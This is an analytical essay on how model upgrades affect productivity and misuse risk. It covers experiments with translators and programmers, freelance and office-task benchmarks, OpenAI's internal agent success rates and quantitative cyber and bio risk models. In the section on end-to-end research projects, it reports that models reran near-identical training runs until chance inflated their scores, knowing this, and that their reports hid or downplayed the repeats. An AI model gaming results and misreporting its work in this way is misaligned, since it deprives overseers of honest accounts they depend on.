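Neither experiment shows that returns are convex. In the translation experiment, each tenfold increase in compute saved about 51 seconds per text. Returns to compute itself were strongly concave, since the second 51 seconds took ten times as much extra compute as the first. The same results look slightly convex when measured as output per hour, because going from 465 seconds per text to 414 adds 1.0 texts an hour, and going from 414 to 363 adds 1.2.

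Merali describes a "convex increase in productivity" in the later paper, but the curve comes from assuming that task times will keep falling by 8% a year. The paper also fits a straight line to earnings per minute. Pay per task is fixed apart from bonuses, so if task times fell by a steady percentage, base earnings per minute would curve upward. The two patterns therefore can't both be exactly right, but the data seem too noisy to tell which fits better.

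### What people do with a better model

The later experiment also showed that people can limit the gain from a better model. On tasks that needed only analysis and writing, the models' own grades rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in compute, but people using AI scored about 4.3 out of seven whichever model they used. They improved the work of weak models, which scored 3.3 to 3.7 alone, and worsened some of the work of the strongest, which scored 5 to 6 alone. For the same increase in compute, the interval for people using AI runs from a fall of 0.33 points to a rise of 0.27, so their grades probably rose more slowly than the models' own, if they rose at all. The translators' grades did rise, so people don't limit the gain this way in all work.

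*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) found a similar narrowing with exam questions. It used data from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), in which people answered questions in math, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while chatting with a model. Working alone, people got 55.5% right, the stronger model 71% and the weaker model 39%. The models were 32 points apart, but the stronger one raised people's scores by only 8 points more than the weaker one did (24 points versus 16), and the margins of error overlapped.

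Across many experiments, people with AI do better than people alone but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, estimate the first difference at 0.53 standard deviations, using 420 papers, and the second at 0.35, using the smaller set of experiments that also tested AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the results, and the researchers checked only small samples. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), an earlier review by the same three researchers found that adding a person helped when the person was better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. A firm that keeps the same person in the same role may therefore benefit less and less from each improvement in the model once the model is better than the person.

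People can also get more from a better model by changing how they use it. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture using either the image model DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3. People using DALL-E 3 made closer copies. When the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3, they got 51% of the improvement. The rest came from people writing different prompts. Having another AI rewrite the prompts reduced the gain by 58%. A firm that tests a new model with its old prompts could miss about half of the benefit.

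### Why catching errors smooths the returns

A person who fixes most of the AI's mistakes prevents them from compounding. The table shows how often the 50-step job ends with no mistakes if someone fixes a given share of the wrong steps. The last column gives the job length at which the upgrade would raise the success rate the most.

| Share of mistakes fixed | Flawless jobs, older model | Flawless jobs, newer model | Gain in points | Length with the largest gain |
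| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36.4% | 60.5% | 24.1 | 69 steps |
| Half | 60.5% | 77.8% | 17.3 | 138 steps |
| 90% | 90.5% | 95.1% | 4.6 | 693 steps |

With a careful person in charge, the upgrade hardly changes the quality of a 50-step job. It still brings a large gain, but only on jobs ten times as long as before. At 12 minutes a step, a job of that length (693 steps) takes about 139 hours, far longer than the tasks in any of these experiments.

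How many mistakes people catch depends on how they work with the AI. Riedl and Weidmann also looked at an older experiment in which people received AI advice with explanations but couldn't discuss it. On every question the AI got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it.

Better AI can also make people less careful. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, show in a theoretical model that a more capable AI can lower output if it fails as often as before. Suppose a report needs 10 units of work, and AI contributes 4 units 90% of the time and nothing the rest of the time. A worker who finds that preparing for the failures takes too much effort does only the other 6 units, so an average of 9.6 get done. If a better AI contributes 8 units, still 90% of the time, the worker saves effort by doing only 2, but the firm gets an average of 9.2.

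### Model upgrades in programmers' own work

In June 2026 a US export control order cut off everyone's access to the model Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Hua (2026) used this as a natural experiment in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*. Most of the programmers who had been using Fable 5 went back to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 11 points lower on a coding benchmark. Hua tracked 297 of them, along with 8,908 programmers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5, and counted how many of their pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) were added to the project within a week.

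Access to Fable 5 raised that share by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Across five other upgrades in 2026, the share fell by 0.9 points (interval from −1.9 to +0.2). Programmers who upgraded completed 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who didn't, but the interval runs from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more. These data are consistent with a gain of several percent, which could easily pay for the upgrade.

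The measure also had little room to improve. Before the upgrades, 94.5% of pull requests made it into the project within a week, and in a sample from the Fable 5 study, authors had approved 95% of the merges themselves. Neither the share nor the count shows how long a change took or how hard it was. Hua suggests that programmers mostly give AI work that the older model could already do, and found no sign that they gave newer models harder work. The comparison of upgrades covers only the week before and the week after each release, so programmers had little time to reorganize their work.

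A longer study at one software company also found no clear extra gain from new models. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 programmers for 28 months and checked whether AI users pulled further ahead of their colleagues after three major model releases. They didn't, but the estimates are very imprecise because only 36 programmers were still working without AI after the last release. The comparison also can't detect any benefit that reached everyone at once.

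### METR's trials with experienced programmers

AI can slow people down even when they think it helps. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a trial for METR with 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and the researchers randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterward thought it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%).

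The programmers accepted less than 44% of what the AI produced, and most reported making major changes to its code. They also knew their projects very well, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues note that AI may well save time on smaller or less familiar projects.

METR (2026) repeated the trial from August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten who had taken part before, tasks now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The change among the returning programmers suggests that better AI helped, but they also had more practice, and the tools around the models had improved.

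The second trial missed some of the people and tasks that gain most from AI, so METR thinks the true savings are probably larger than it measured. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 an hour to $50 probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed were keeping some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Some programmers also worked on something else while an AI agent was busy, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken.

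*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This fits METR's explanation, because leaving out such tasks would lower the average. Instead of using a trial, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, works backward from the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic and concludes that coding agents have more than doubled its researchers' effective output. His estimate assumes that each line of code is as good as before, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

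### Who gains the most

Early experiments compared people working with AI to people working without it. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found in 2023 that ChatGPT cut the time professionals needed for writing tasks by about 40%, and that weaker writers gained more. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer support, where AI raised productivity by 14% on average and by 34% for novices, as *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) reports. The AI likely passed on the best workers' methods to the rest, according to *Generative AI in Action* (2026). Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that consultants with GPT-4 worked about 25% faster and did better work on tasks that suited it, but were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer on a task chosen to be beyond it.

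In most later experiments, AI narrowed gaps in skill. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026) randomly gave AI to some of 1,174 adults doing a business task, and the less educated gained substantially more. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that AI shrank the skill gap on their exam questions by about 59%. Among the translators, ten times the compute saved the slower half about 90 seconds per text and the faster half about 21. Merali reports these savings as 21.1% and 4.9%, but both percentages seem to be based on the same average time. Measured against each group's own average time, the slower half's percentage saving is probably less than four times the faster half's.

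These results suggest that returns to AI are concave in human skill, meaning that AI adds less the more skilled its user already is. The next model could still add more than the last. Suppose one worker scores 60 on a task and another scores 80, and each adopts the AI's answer whenever it is better. A model that scores 70 adds 10 points for the first worker and none for the second. A model that scores 90 adds 30 points for the first and 10 for the second. The stronger worker's returns are therefore convex in the model's score over this range.

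Skill at using AI can also open new gaps between people. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports a trial in which participants taught themselves a technical subject with or without AI. The gains from AI depended on how well people could get useful answers out of the model and check them, and those who were bad at this gained little or even did worse. Grades and prior knowledge didn't predict who gained. A firm may therefore need to know both how good its staff are at their work and how well they use AI.

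### What short, separate tasks leave out

Each step in the running example takes 12 minutes, so a ten-minute translation is less than one step and a 26-minute office task is about two. The upgrade raises the chance of a flawless result by about 2 percentage points on a two-step task, compared with 24 on the 50-step job. An experiment with short tasks could therefore find a small effect even if the firm's estimate for the long job were right.

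Fixed tasks also prevent people from reorganizing their work. Nobody in the translation experiment could use a better AI model to take on longer texts, skip a check or hand over several steps at once. Such changes produce the large gains in the economic models of Demirer and colleagues and of Gans and Goldfarb.

Short experiments also miss benefits that come with practice. At the company He and colleagues studied, output per programmer took ten months to roughly double after management set doubling as a target. Starting to use AI raised a programmer's output by about 12%, and output kept rising as they used AI more. Productive programmers may use more AI, so practice may not have caused all of the increase.

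The same company shows how producing more code can add work for reviewers. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and automated review took over much of the rest. An experiment that timed only the writing of code would have measured the extra output but not the extra reviewing. The rate at which programmers had to undo changes stayed flat, so the lighter human review had not yet caused obvious damage.

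People can also learn less when they use AI, which their performance on a single task doesn't show. Aouad and colleagues describe a trial in which programmers used a code library that was new to them. Those with AI weren't significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a later test of how well they understood the library. If the firm in the running example depends on people who can spot the AI's mistakes, a similar loss of understanding could slowly offset part of the savings from each upgrade.

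## Checking the estimate against tests of AI working alone

The effect of a small gain in reliability per step should be clearest when no person fixes mistakes along the way. Tests in which AI has to deliver a finished job by itself can check this.

### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already done for clients. The projects include video games, product designs, architecture and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages were higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because some projects were very large.

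An agent gets the same written brief and files as the freelancer. Trained evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Evaluators give no partial credit. Mazeika and colleagues first tried grading with detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy a checklist and still fall short of professional standards.

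In October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published 13 months later, gives 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2's 20-point lead is very unlikely to be due to chance, because two equally good models scored on 230 projects would rarely differ by more than 8 points.

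The table converts these scores into two other measures. The first is the average number of mistakes per project, assuming that mistakes are independent and that a single mistake spoils the project. The second is the index's own rating, which works like a chess rating and gives the human freelancers 1,000 points.

| Projects completed | Spoiling mistakes per project | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
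| 2.5% | 3.7 | 360 |
| 21% | 1.6 | 770 |
| 41.3% | 0.9 | 940 |

On this reading, Fable 5.2 completes about twice as many projects as GPT-6 Astra because it makes 43% fewer mistakes. If the median project consists of 12-minute steps, Astra makes a mistake on about 2.7% of steps and Fable 5.2 on about 1.5%. A difference of just over one percentage point per step would therefore roughly double the number of finished projects.

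### Convex returns or different training

The number of mistakes in the table comes from a formula that assumes compounding, so it can't be evidence for compounding. A better check is to compare the same models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability that combines scores from many benchmarks. In late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which both scored 166. The two leaders also roughly tied on the freelance projects, as one would expect if general ability determines success on projects, but one can't tell from a tie whether the returns are convex. Fable 5.2, which scored much higher on the projects, came out after that ranking.

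Different training could also explain Fable 5.2's lead. Anthropic reports improvements in coding, reasoning and vision. Vision may matter a lot for these projects, because someone who designs a room or edits a video has to look at the result. If a model often fails to notice that a drawing looks wrong, fixing that weakness could greatly increase the number of projects it finishes while barely changing its score on a general index. Fable 5.2's high effort setting may have helped too.

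The overall scores fit both explanations, but results on individual projects could help distinguish them. If Fable 5.2 makes fewer mistakes of every kind, its relative lead should grow with the length of the project. Suppose it completes 41% of 11.5-hour projects and Astra completes 21%. If the risk of failure per hour is constant, they would complete 64% and 46% of projects half as long, but 17% and 4% of projects twice as long. If better vision explains the lead, the lead should appear mainly in visual projects, whatever their length.

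All-or-nothing scoring also lowers scores on the freelance projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from their own organization, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and scored the results against a rubric. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both averaged 65%. The work differs from the freelance projects, but scoring alone could account for a gap this large. If a model has a 65% chance of getting each of four independent parts right, it has only an 18% chance of getting all four right.

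### What a finished project is worth

The Remote Labor Index has two measures in dollars. The first, *dollars earned*, adds up what freelancers charged for the projects that an agent completes. The scored projects cost $143,991 in total. If the completed projects had cost the average amount, Fable 5.2 would have earned about $59,000 and GPT-6 Astra about $30,000. The actual earnings could be quite different, since a single $10,000 project makes up 7% of the total.

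The second measure, *autoflation*, is the percentage by which the total cost of all the projects falls if a client uses the cheapest successful method for each one. It leaves out the cost of finding out which projects AI can do. Suppose a freelancer charges $200, an AI attempt costs $10, and the client needs an hour, worth $50, to check the result. If the client knew in advance where AI would succeed and skipped the check, a 21% success rate would save 20%, and a 41.3% success rate would save 39%.

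A client who has to try AI first, and hire the freelancer when it fails, would do much worse. The average cost per project would be $218 with the weaker model and $177 with the stronger one. AI saves this client money only when it succeeds more than 30% of the time, so the weaker model is worth nothing to them, even though it earns thousands of dollars on the index.

### Office work with full instructions

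AI did much better on a test of office work from the same month as the first freelance scores. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and the tasks take an expert seven hours on average. Other experts compared AI's work with a human expert's on 220 of the tasks without being told which was which. They rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the human's 47.6% of the time. Newer models have since replaced all the models in this comparison.

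The difference in task length explains only part of the gap between 47.6% and 2.5%. If the risk of failure per hour is constant, a model that completes 47.6% of seven-hour tasks would complete about 30% of 11.5-hour tasks and 5% of 28.9-hour tasks. The kind of work matters too, since the freelance projects include much more design, audio and video.

Context may matter as well. GDPval's prompts contain all the information needed for the task, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when given less context. The tasks also leave out conversations with colleagues, proprietary software and knowledge that people pick up on the job. GDPval's grading is also noisier, which tends to pull scores toward the middle. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, compared with more than 94% for the evaluators of the freelance projects.

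One experiment in the paper supports the idea that a narrow fix can matter. Over half of the PDF files that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. Without changing the model, the researchers told it to check its work carefully and look at the finished pages. The squares disappeared, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

OpenAI's models improved roughly linearly over time on GDPval, which is consistent with compounding. If the average number of mistakes per task falls by a fixed percentage each month, the success rate rises almost in a straight line between about 15% and 65%.

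Patwardhan and colleagues value each task by multiplying the time an expert needs by the occupation's median wage. A seven-hour task at $50 an hour is worth $350, whatever the client gains from it. If checking takes an hour and AI succeeds 47.6% of the time, trying AI once and doing the task by hand only if it fails cuts the average time from 7 hours to 4.7. People in the test's 44 occupations earn a total of $3 trillion a year, but AI that matched experts on half of the tasks couldn't do half of the work behind that pay, because the test leaves out so much of what those jobs involve.

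### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Researchers at OpenAI give their coding agents whatever work they need done, often without explaining the full context. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often the agents complete this work without human help. The table gives the results as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

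| Time a person would need | Success in March | Success in October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates rose by 23 and 22 percentage points in the two groups, about as much as in the 50-step job when the error rate per step halves. By the same formula, the average number of spoiling mistakes fell by nearly half in each. But success declined less with length than a constant risk of failure would imply. At a constant risk, agents that complete 46% of the shorter tasks would complete 21% of tasks twice as long. They completed 35%, which fits Ord's finding that the risk of failure declines as a task goes on.

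OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The figures understate the gain if researchers handed over harder work as the agents improved, and overstate it if they learned which requests work. OpenAI's earlier report of the same name, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), explains that an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and that the success rates leave out uncertain cases. If the classifier rarely recognized failures, the agents would look better than they are.

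Success also varied widely by kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. A project that needed one task of each kind would succeed about 20% of the time if the failures were unrelated.

The report measures the cost of the agents in dollars, but not the value of their work. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, up from about $600 in mid-August. EconoTimes notes that the October increase can reflect more activity, more expensive models or changes in how the agents work. The closest thing to a valuation is a survey in which the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the agents. The choice was hypothetical, and people often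 misjudge how much AI helps them.

### Naam's case against the benchmarks

Naam cites these figures from OpenAI, and similar ones from Google, against the benchmarks. He converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR time horizons. At 80% success, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google for the same models. For the best model available on September 1, he gets 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

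Part of the larger gap comes from the conversion. The longest horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported for a public model in November was 27 hours at 50% success. The corresponding 80% horizon would be about 9 hours if the risk is constant and about 4 hours if it declines as Ord now thinks. Those figures are still about 20 to 43 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so most of Naam's gap remains.

The agents' failures must be concentrated in certain requests, which they fail even when the work is short. These failures lower the average success rate over all requests, which is why the horizon at 80% success is only 12 minutes. If agents instead failed one in five of the steps in the 50-step job, they would complete less than 4% of three-hour tasks, but OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks of about that length.

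Some of those requests may be impossible, an objection Naam lists among the responses to his argument. Suppose nobody could complete 10% of the requests, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea can't work. An agent would then have to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, this cuts the agent's 80% horizon roughly in half. If 15% were impossible, the horizon would fall to about a quarter of its original length, and above 20% there would be no 80% horizon at all. Benchmark designers try to remove impossible tasks, so horizons measured on benchmarks don't shrink this way.

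OpenAI's November figures count only tasks that agents complete without human help. According to OpenAI's September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. An agent that needs a two-minute correction during a six-hour task may still save nearly six hours, and might have succeeded without it.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies whose data Naam uses. METR's assessment found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Fable 5.2's lead on the freelance projects also suggests that Anthropic is ahead. But 43% fewer mistakes would lengthen a horizon by only 1.8 times at constant risk, or 2.6 times if the risk declines, far too little to explain a ratio of 33.

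Missing context probably explains much of the rest. A researcher's request may depend on last week's meeting or an unwritten rule about the code, while a benchmark task has to make sense to an outsider. Naam is right that this difficulty is part of real work, but a company may be able to reduce it without a better model, by writing fuller instructions or giving agents access to more of its records.

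Naam's other claim, that internal horizons are growing much more slowly than forecasts imply, has weaker support. If we fit Ord's newer curve to the two groups of OpenAI tasks, treating them as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon grows from about 35 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. It doubles every 3.7 months, almost exactly as fast as METR's horizons. The 80% horizon grows from about 3 minutes to 10 over the same period, doubling every 4.3 months; Naam tracks this horizon from June to October. These estimates rest on two success rates for each month, and the mix of tasks may have changed, so the close match with METR could be a coincidence. But the figures suggest that AI's horizons on work inside a company can be much shorter than on benchmarks and still grow almost as fast.

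### Research projects from start to finish

An AI that completes more of the tasks researchers give it may still be unable to carry out a whole research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training on text. Each model had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced that method.

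GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. Its method also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for that. The gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 didn't improve on the starting point.

Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and their private reasoning showed they knew this would inflate the score. Sol's report didn't mention the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Someone who uses AI for research would therefore have to check every result, which could take longer than checking honest work of the same quality.

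Owen and Bye also report that models had trouble carrying out the human method even when they already knew it, so coming up with the idea was not their only weakness. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several experiments went badly. Giving Fable 5 the paper itself wasn't enough either.

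An earlier test separated the engineering from the research more clearly. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues gave agents six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents misjudged what was worth publishing and were bad at abandoning approaches that didn't work. The researchers would probably also have rejected papers from an agent that wrote slightly better code.

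Both tests cost thousands of dollars in computing, but neither measures the value of the research. A method that achieves 15% of an existing method's gain and slows training may be worth nothing to a company that can use the existing one for free. If the next model found something slightly better than any known method, the company could use it in every later model it trains. The value of AI research could therefore jump when it first beats the best human method, but these tests involve only three research problems, so they can't show how close that is.

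## Estimating the effect on dangerous tasks

A slightly better AI model can also help people who want to do damage. A regulator can estimate the harm they are likely to cause in a year as

people who try × attempts per person × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models cyberattacks with these four factors. A gain in AI capability may enable people who lacked the skill to attempt attacks, let each attacker try more often, make attempts more likely to work, or let attackers reach richer targets. Because the factors multiply, a 20% rise in each of them roughly doubles the harm.

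If a new model doubles the number of attempts and triples the chance of success, harm rises sixfold. Murray and colleagues divide such an increase between its causes by taking logarithms, which here attributes 39% of the rise to the extra attempts and 61% to the higher chance of success.

*Uplift* is how much having the AI increases a person's chance of completing a task. Researchers can measure it in a controlled trial by giving the model to one group and not to another. If the chance of success rises from 0.5% to 1.5%, the uplift is only one percentage point, but expected harm triples if nothing else changes. The ratio is therefore more useful to a regulator than the difference.

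### Why cheap retries help an attacker

Suppose a harmful project has 50 steps that must all go right, and AI's reliability per step rises from 90% to 92%. The chance of completing the project, by the usual compounding formula, rises from 0.5% to 1.5%. A firm that had to check every attempt by hand would have no use for either model. An attacker who can try many times is in a different position. If P is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

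1 − (1 − P)ⁿ.

| Attempts | At least one success, 90% per step | At least one success, 92% per step | Average number of successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.005 → 0.015 |
| 10 | 5% | 14% | 0.05 → 0.15 |
| 100 | 40% | 79% | 0.5 → 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 99.4% | Almost 100% | 5 → 15 |

With 1,000 attempts, the better model hardly changes the chance of at least one success, but it still triples the average number of successes. The average matters more if each success harms another person.

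Attackers benefit from retries because failure often does them little harm. A scammer loses almost nothing when someone ignores a message, and usually knows when one has worked. A firm is in a similar position if its software can check the AI's work for free. The ability to work for longer without help also makes retries easier. Axios reported in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) that this ability was enabling brute-force attacks, which try a great many possibilities.

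### When failures are costly or shared

Retries help much less when each one costs money. If a success is worth $10,000 to the attacker and an attempt costs $100, the attack is profitable only if it succeeds more than 1% of the time, which requires a reliability of 91.2% per step. The attacker would lose an average of $48 per attempt with the older model and gain $55 with the newer one, so this small improvement makes the attack profitable. If an attempt costs $1,000, the attacker would lose money with either model, and reliability would have to reach 95.5% per step to break even.

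Failures can also get the attacker caught. Suppose each failed attempt has a probability *d* of ending the attacker's efforts for good. Someone who keeps going until they succeed or get caught then succeeds with probability

P / (P + d(1 − P)).

If *d* is 10%, the chance is 5% with the older model and 14% with the newer one. If *d* is 50%, the chances are 1% and 3%. A project that takes months and is likely to attract attention therefore gives an attacker little opportunity to make up for unreliable AI by trying again.

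The attempts may not be independent either, since models tend to fail repeatedly at the same tasks. Suppose an attack can never work on 90% of targets and works on the rest at ten times its average rate. At least one of a hundred attempts against a single randomly chosen target then succeeds about 10% of the time with either model, so the upgrade adds almost nothing. But correlated failures give little protection overall if an attacker makes one attempt on each of 100 different targets. The chance of at least one success is then still 40% with the older model and 79% with the newer one.

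### The attacker's hardest step

A cyberattack can have bottlenecks, like any other project. Murray and colleagues break each attack into stages and assume the attacker must complete all of them. The chance of success is then the chance of completing the first stage, times the chance of completing the second given the first, and so on.

Suppose a project has five stages, and an attacker has a 90% chance of completing each of the first four but only a 5% chance of completing the last. The project would succeed 3.3% of the time. Even if AI guaranteed success in the first four stages, that rate would rise only to 5%, an increase of about half. Raising the chance of completing the last stage from 5% to 10% would double the project's success rate. A model could therefore score highly on a test of how much it helps with the easy stages, yet add little danger.

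The limit is weaker if the attacker has more than one way past the hard stage. An attacker who tries two independent methods, each of which works 5% of the time, gets through 9.75% of the time. This partly reconciles the O-ring argument with Charles Jones's point that a hacker may need to break only one part of the financial system. The attacker can choose the weakest part, but still has to complete every stage of the attack on it.

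Finding the hard stages takes evidence about real attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Rodriguez and colleagues that drew on more than 12,000 incidents in which attackers used AI. The study counted a stage as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's resources, then measured how much AI reduced the resources that stage required. Looking at the probability of success instead could identify different bottlenecks, because a stage can take many resources but almost always work.

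### Risk models for biology

Several researchers have tried to estimate how much a gain in AI capability would increase the risk of harm. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) considers the risk that a lone attacker deliberately causes an epidemic. He imagines AI that raises the share of science graduates who can do the necessary laboratory work by 10 percentage points and helps them write attack plans that a panel of experts rates as satisfactory. He estimates that if developers and governments did nothing in response, the annual probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%.

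In this model, the number of people with the ability rises 11-fold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The risk rises only about sevenfold because Righetti assumes that the people who gain the ability are less likely to use it than the biologists who already have it. He keeps the chance that an attack turns into an epidemic at 20%, and the average number of deaths if it does at 2.5 million.

The death toll estimate is based on centuries of data on natural epidemics, while the 20% relies heavily on private conversations with experts. The number of capable people who would try is especially uncertain, because attempts are rare and public records can omit plots that the police stopped. For one poison, public records imply about one US incident every three years, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

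His 90% range for the risk with AI therefore runs from 0.15% to 13%. Much of the uncertainty affects the estimates with and without AI in the same way, so the sevenfold increase is probably more reliable than either estimate. Eleven reviewers who filled in the model themselves gave median estimates of 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it.

A larger survey found a similar increase. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median estimate from 46 experts was a 0.3% annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several hypothetical capabilities. Righetti used data from this survey, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

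Experts can also be wrong about uplift itself. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a laboratory trial with novices. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 5% did. Virologists did worst, with a median forecast of 40%, while people with a strong record in general forecasting predicted 16%.

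Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to suppose that a later trial found AI raised novices' success rate in the laboratory from 5% to 25%. The median forecast for the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 then rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. So a fivefold increase in laboratory success slightly more than doubled the forecast risk. That is plausible if most of the people who gain the skill would never use it to cause harm, or would fail at another step.

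### Risk models for cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are more common than biological attacks, but data on their success rates are still poor because attackers rarely publish their failures. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) used expert judgment to turn test scores into a probability for only one step of an attack. Murray and colleagues extended the approach to nine complete scenarios, from simple email scams to espionage by states.

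The researchers asked nine security experts how each factor in one scenario would change if AI could solve particular problems from two benchmarks. The experts gave a best guess and a range, discussed their answers, and then revised them. For the other scenarios, the researchers used a language model to play five different experts, and one human expert looked for implausible answers. The researchers then drew random numbers from the ranges many times to get a distribution for the yearly damage.

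The best AI of October 2025 increased the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios, and AI that could solve all of the chosen problems increased it further. No single factor explained most of the increase across scenarios. In the two scenarios where AI seemed to reduce damage, the estimate fell partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those used for attacks without AI. The narrower ranges cut off the rare, very costly attacks that raise the average.

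These models are a poor guide to the effect of one small gain. In the scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less damage from AI that could solve a harder problem and all the easier ones than from AI that could solve only the easier ones. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. The models are more useful for showing which assumptions people disagree about, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack.

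### Capability thresholds in safety frameworks

According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AI developers' safety frameworks most commonly use capability thresholds. If tests show that a model has reached a certain level of dangerous ability, the developer has to apply stronger protections, even without a reliable estimate of harm.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such levels. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it releases a model that reaches the High level. At the Critical level, it also needs safeguards during development. In cybersecurity, a model can reach the Critical level if, without human help, it finds unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and works out how to exploit them.

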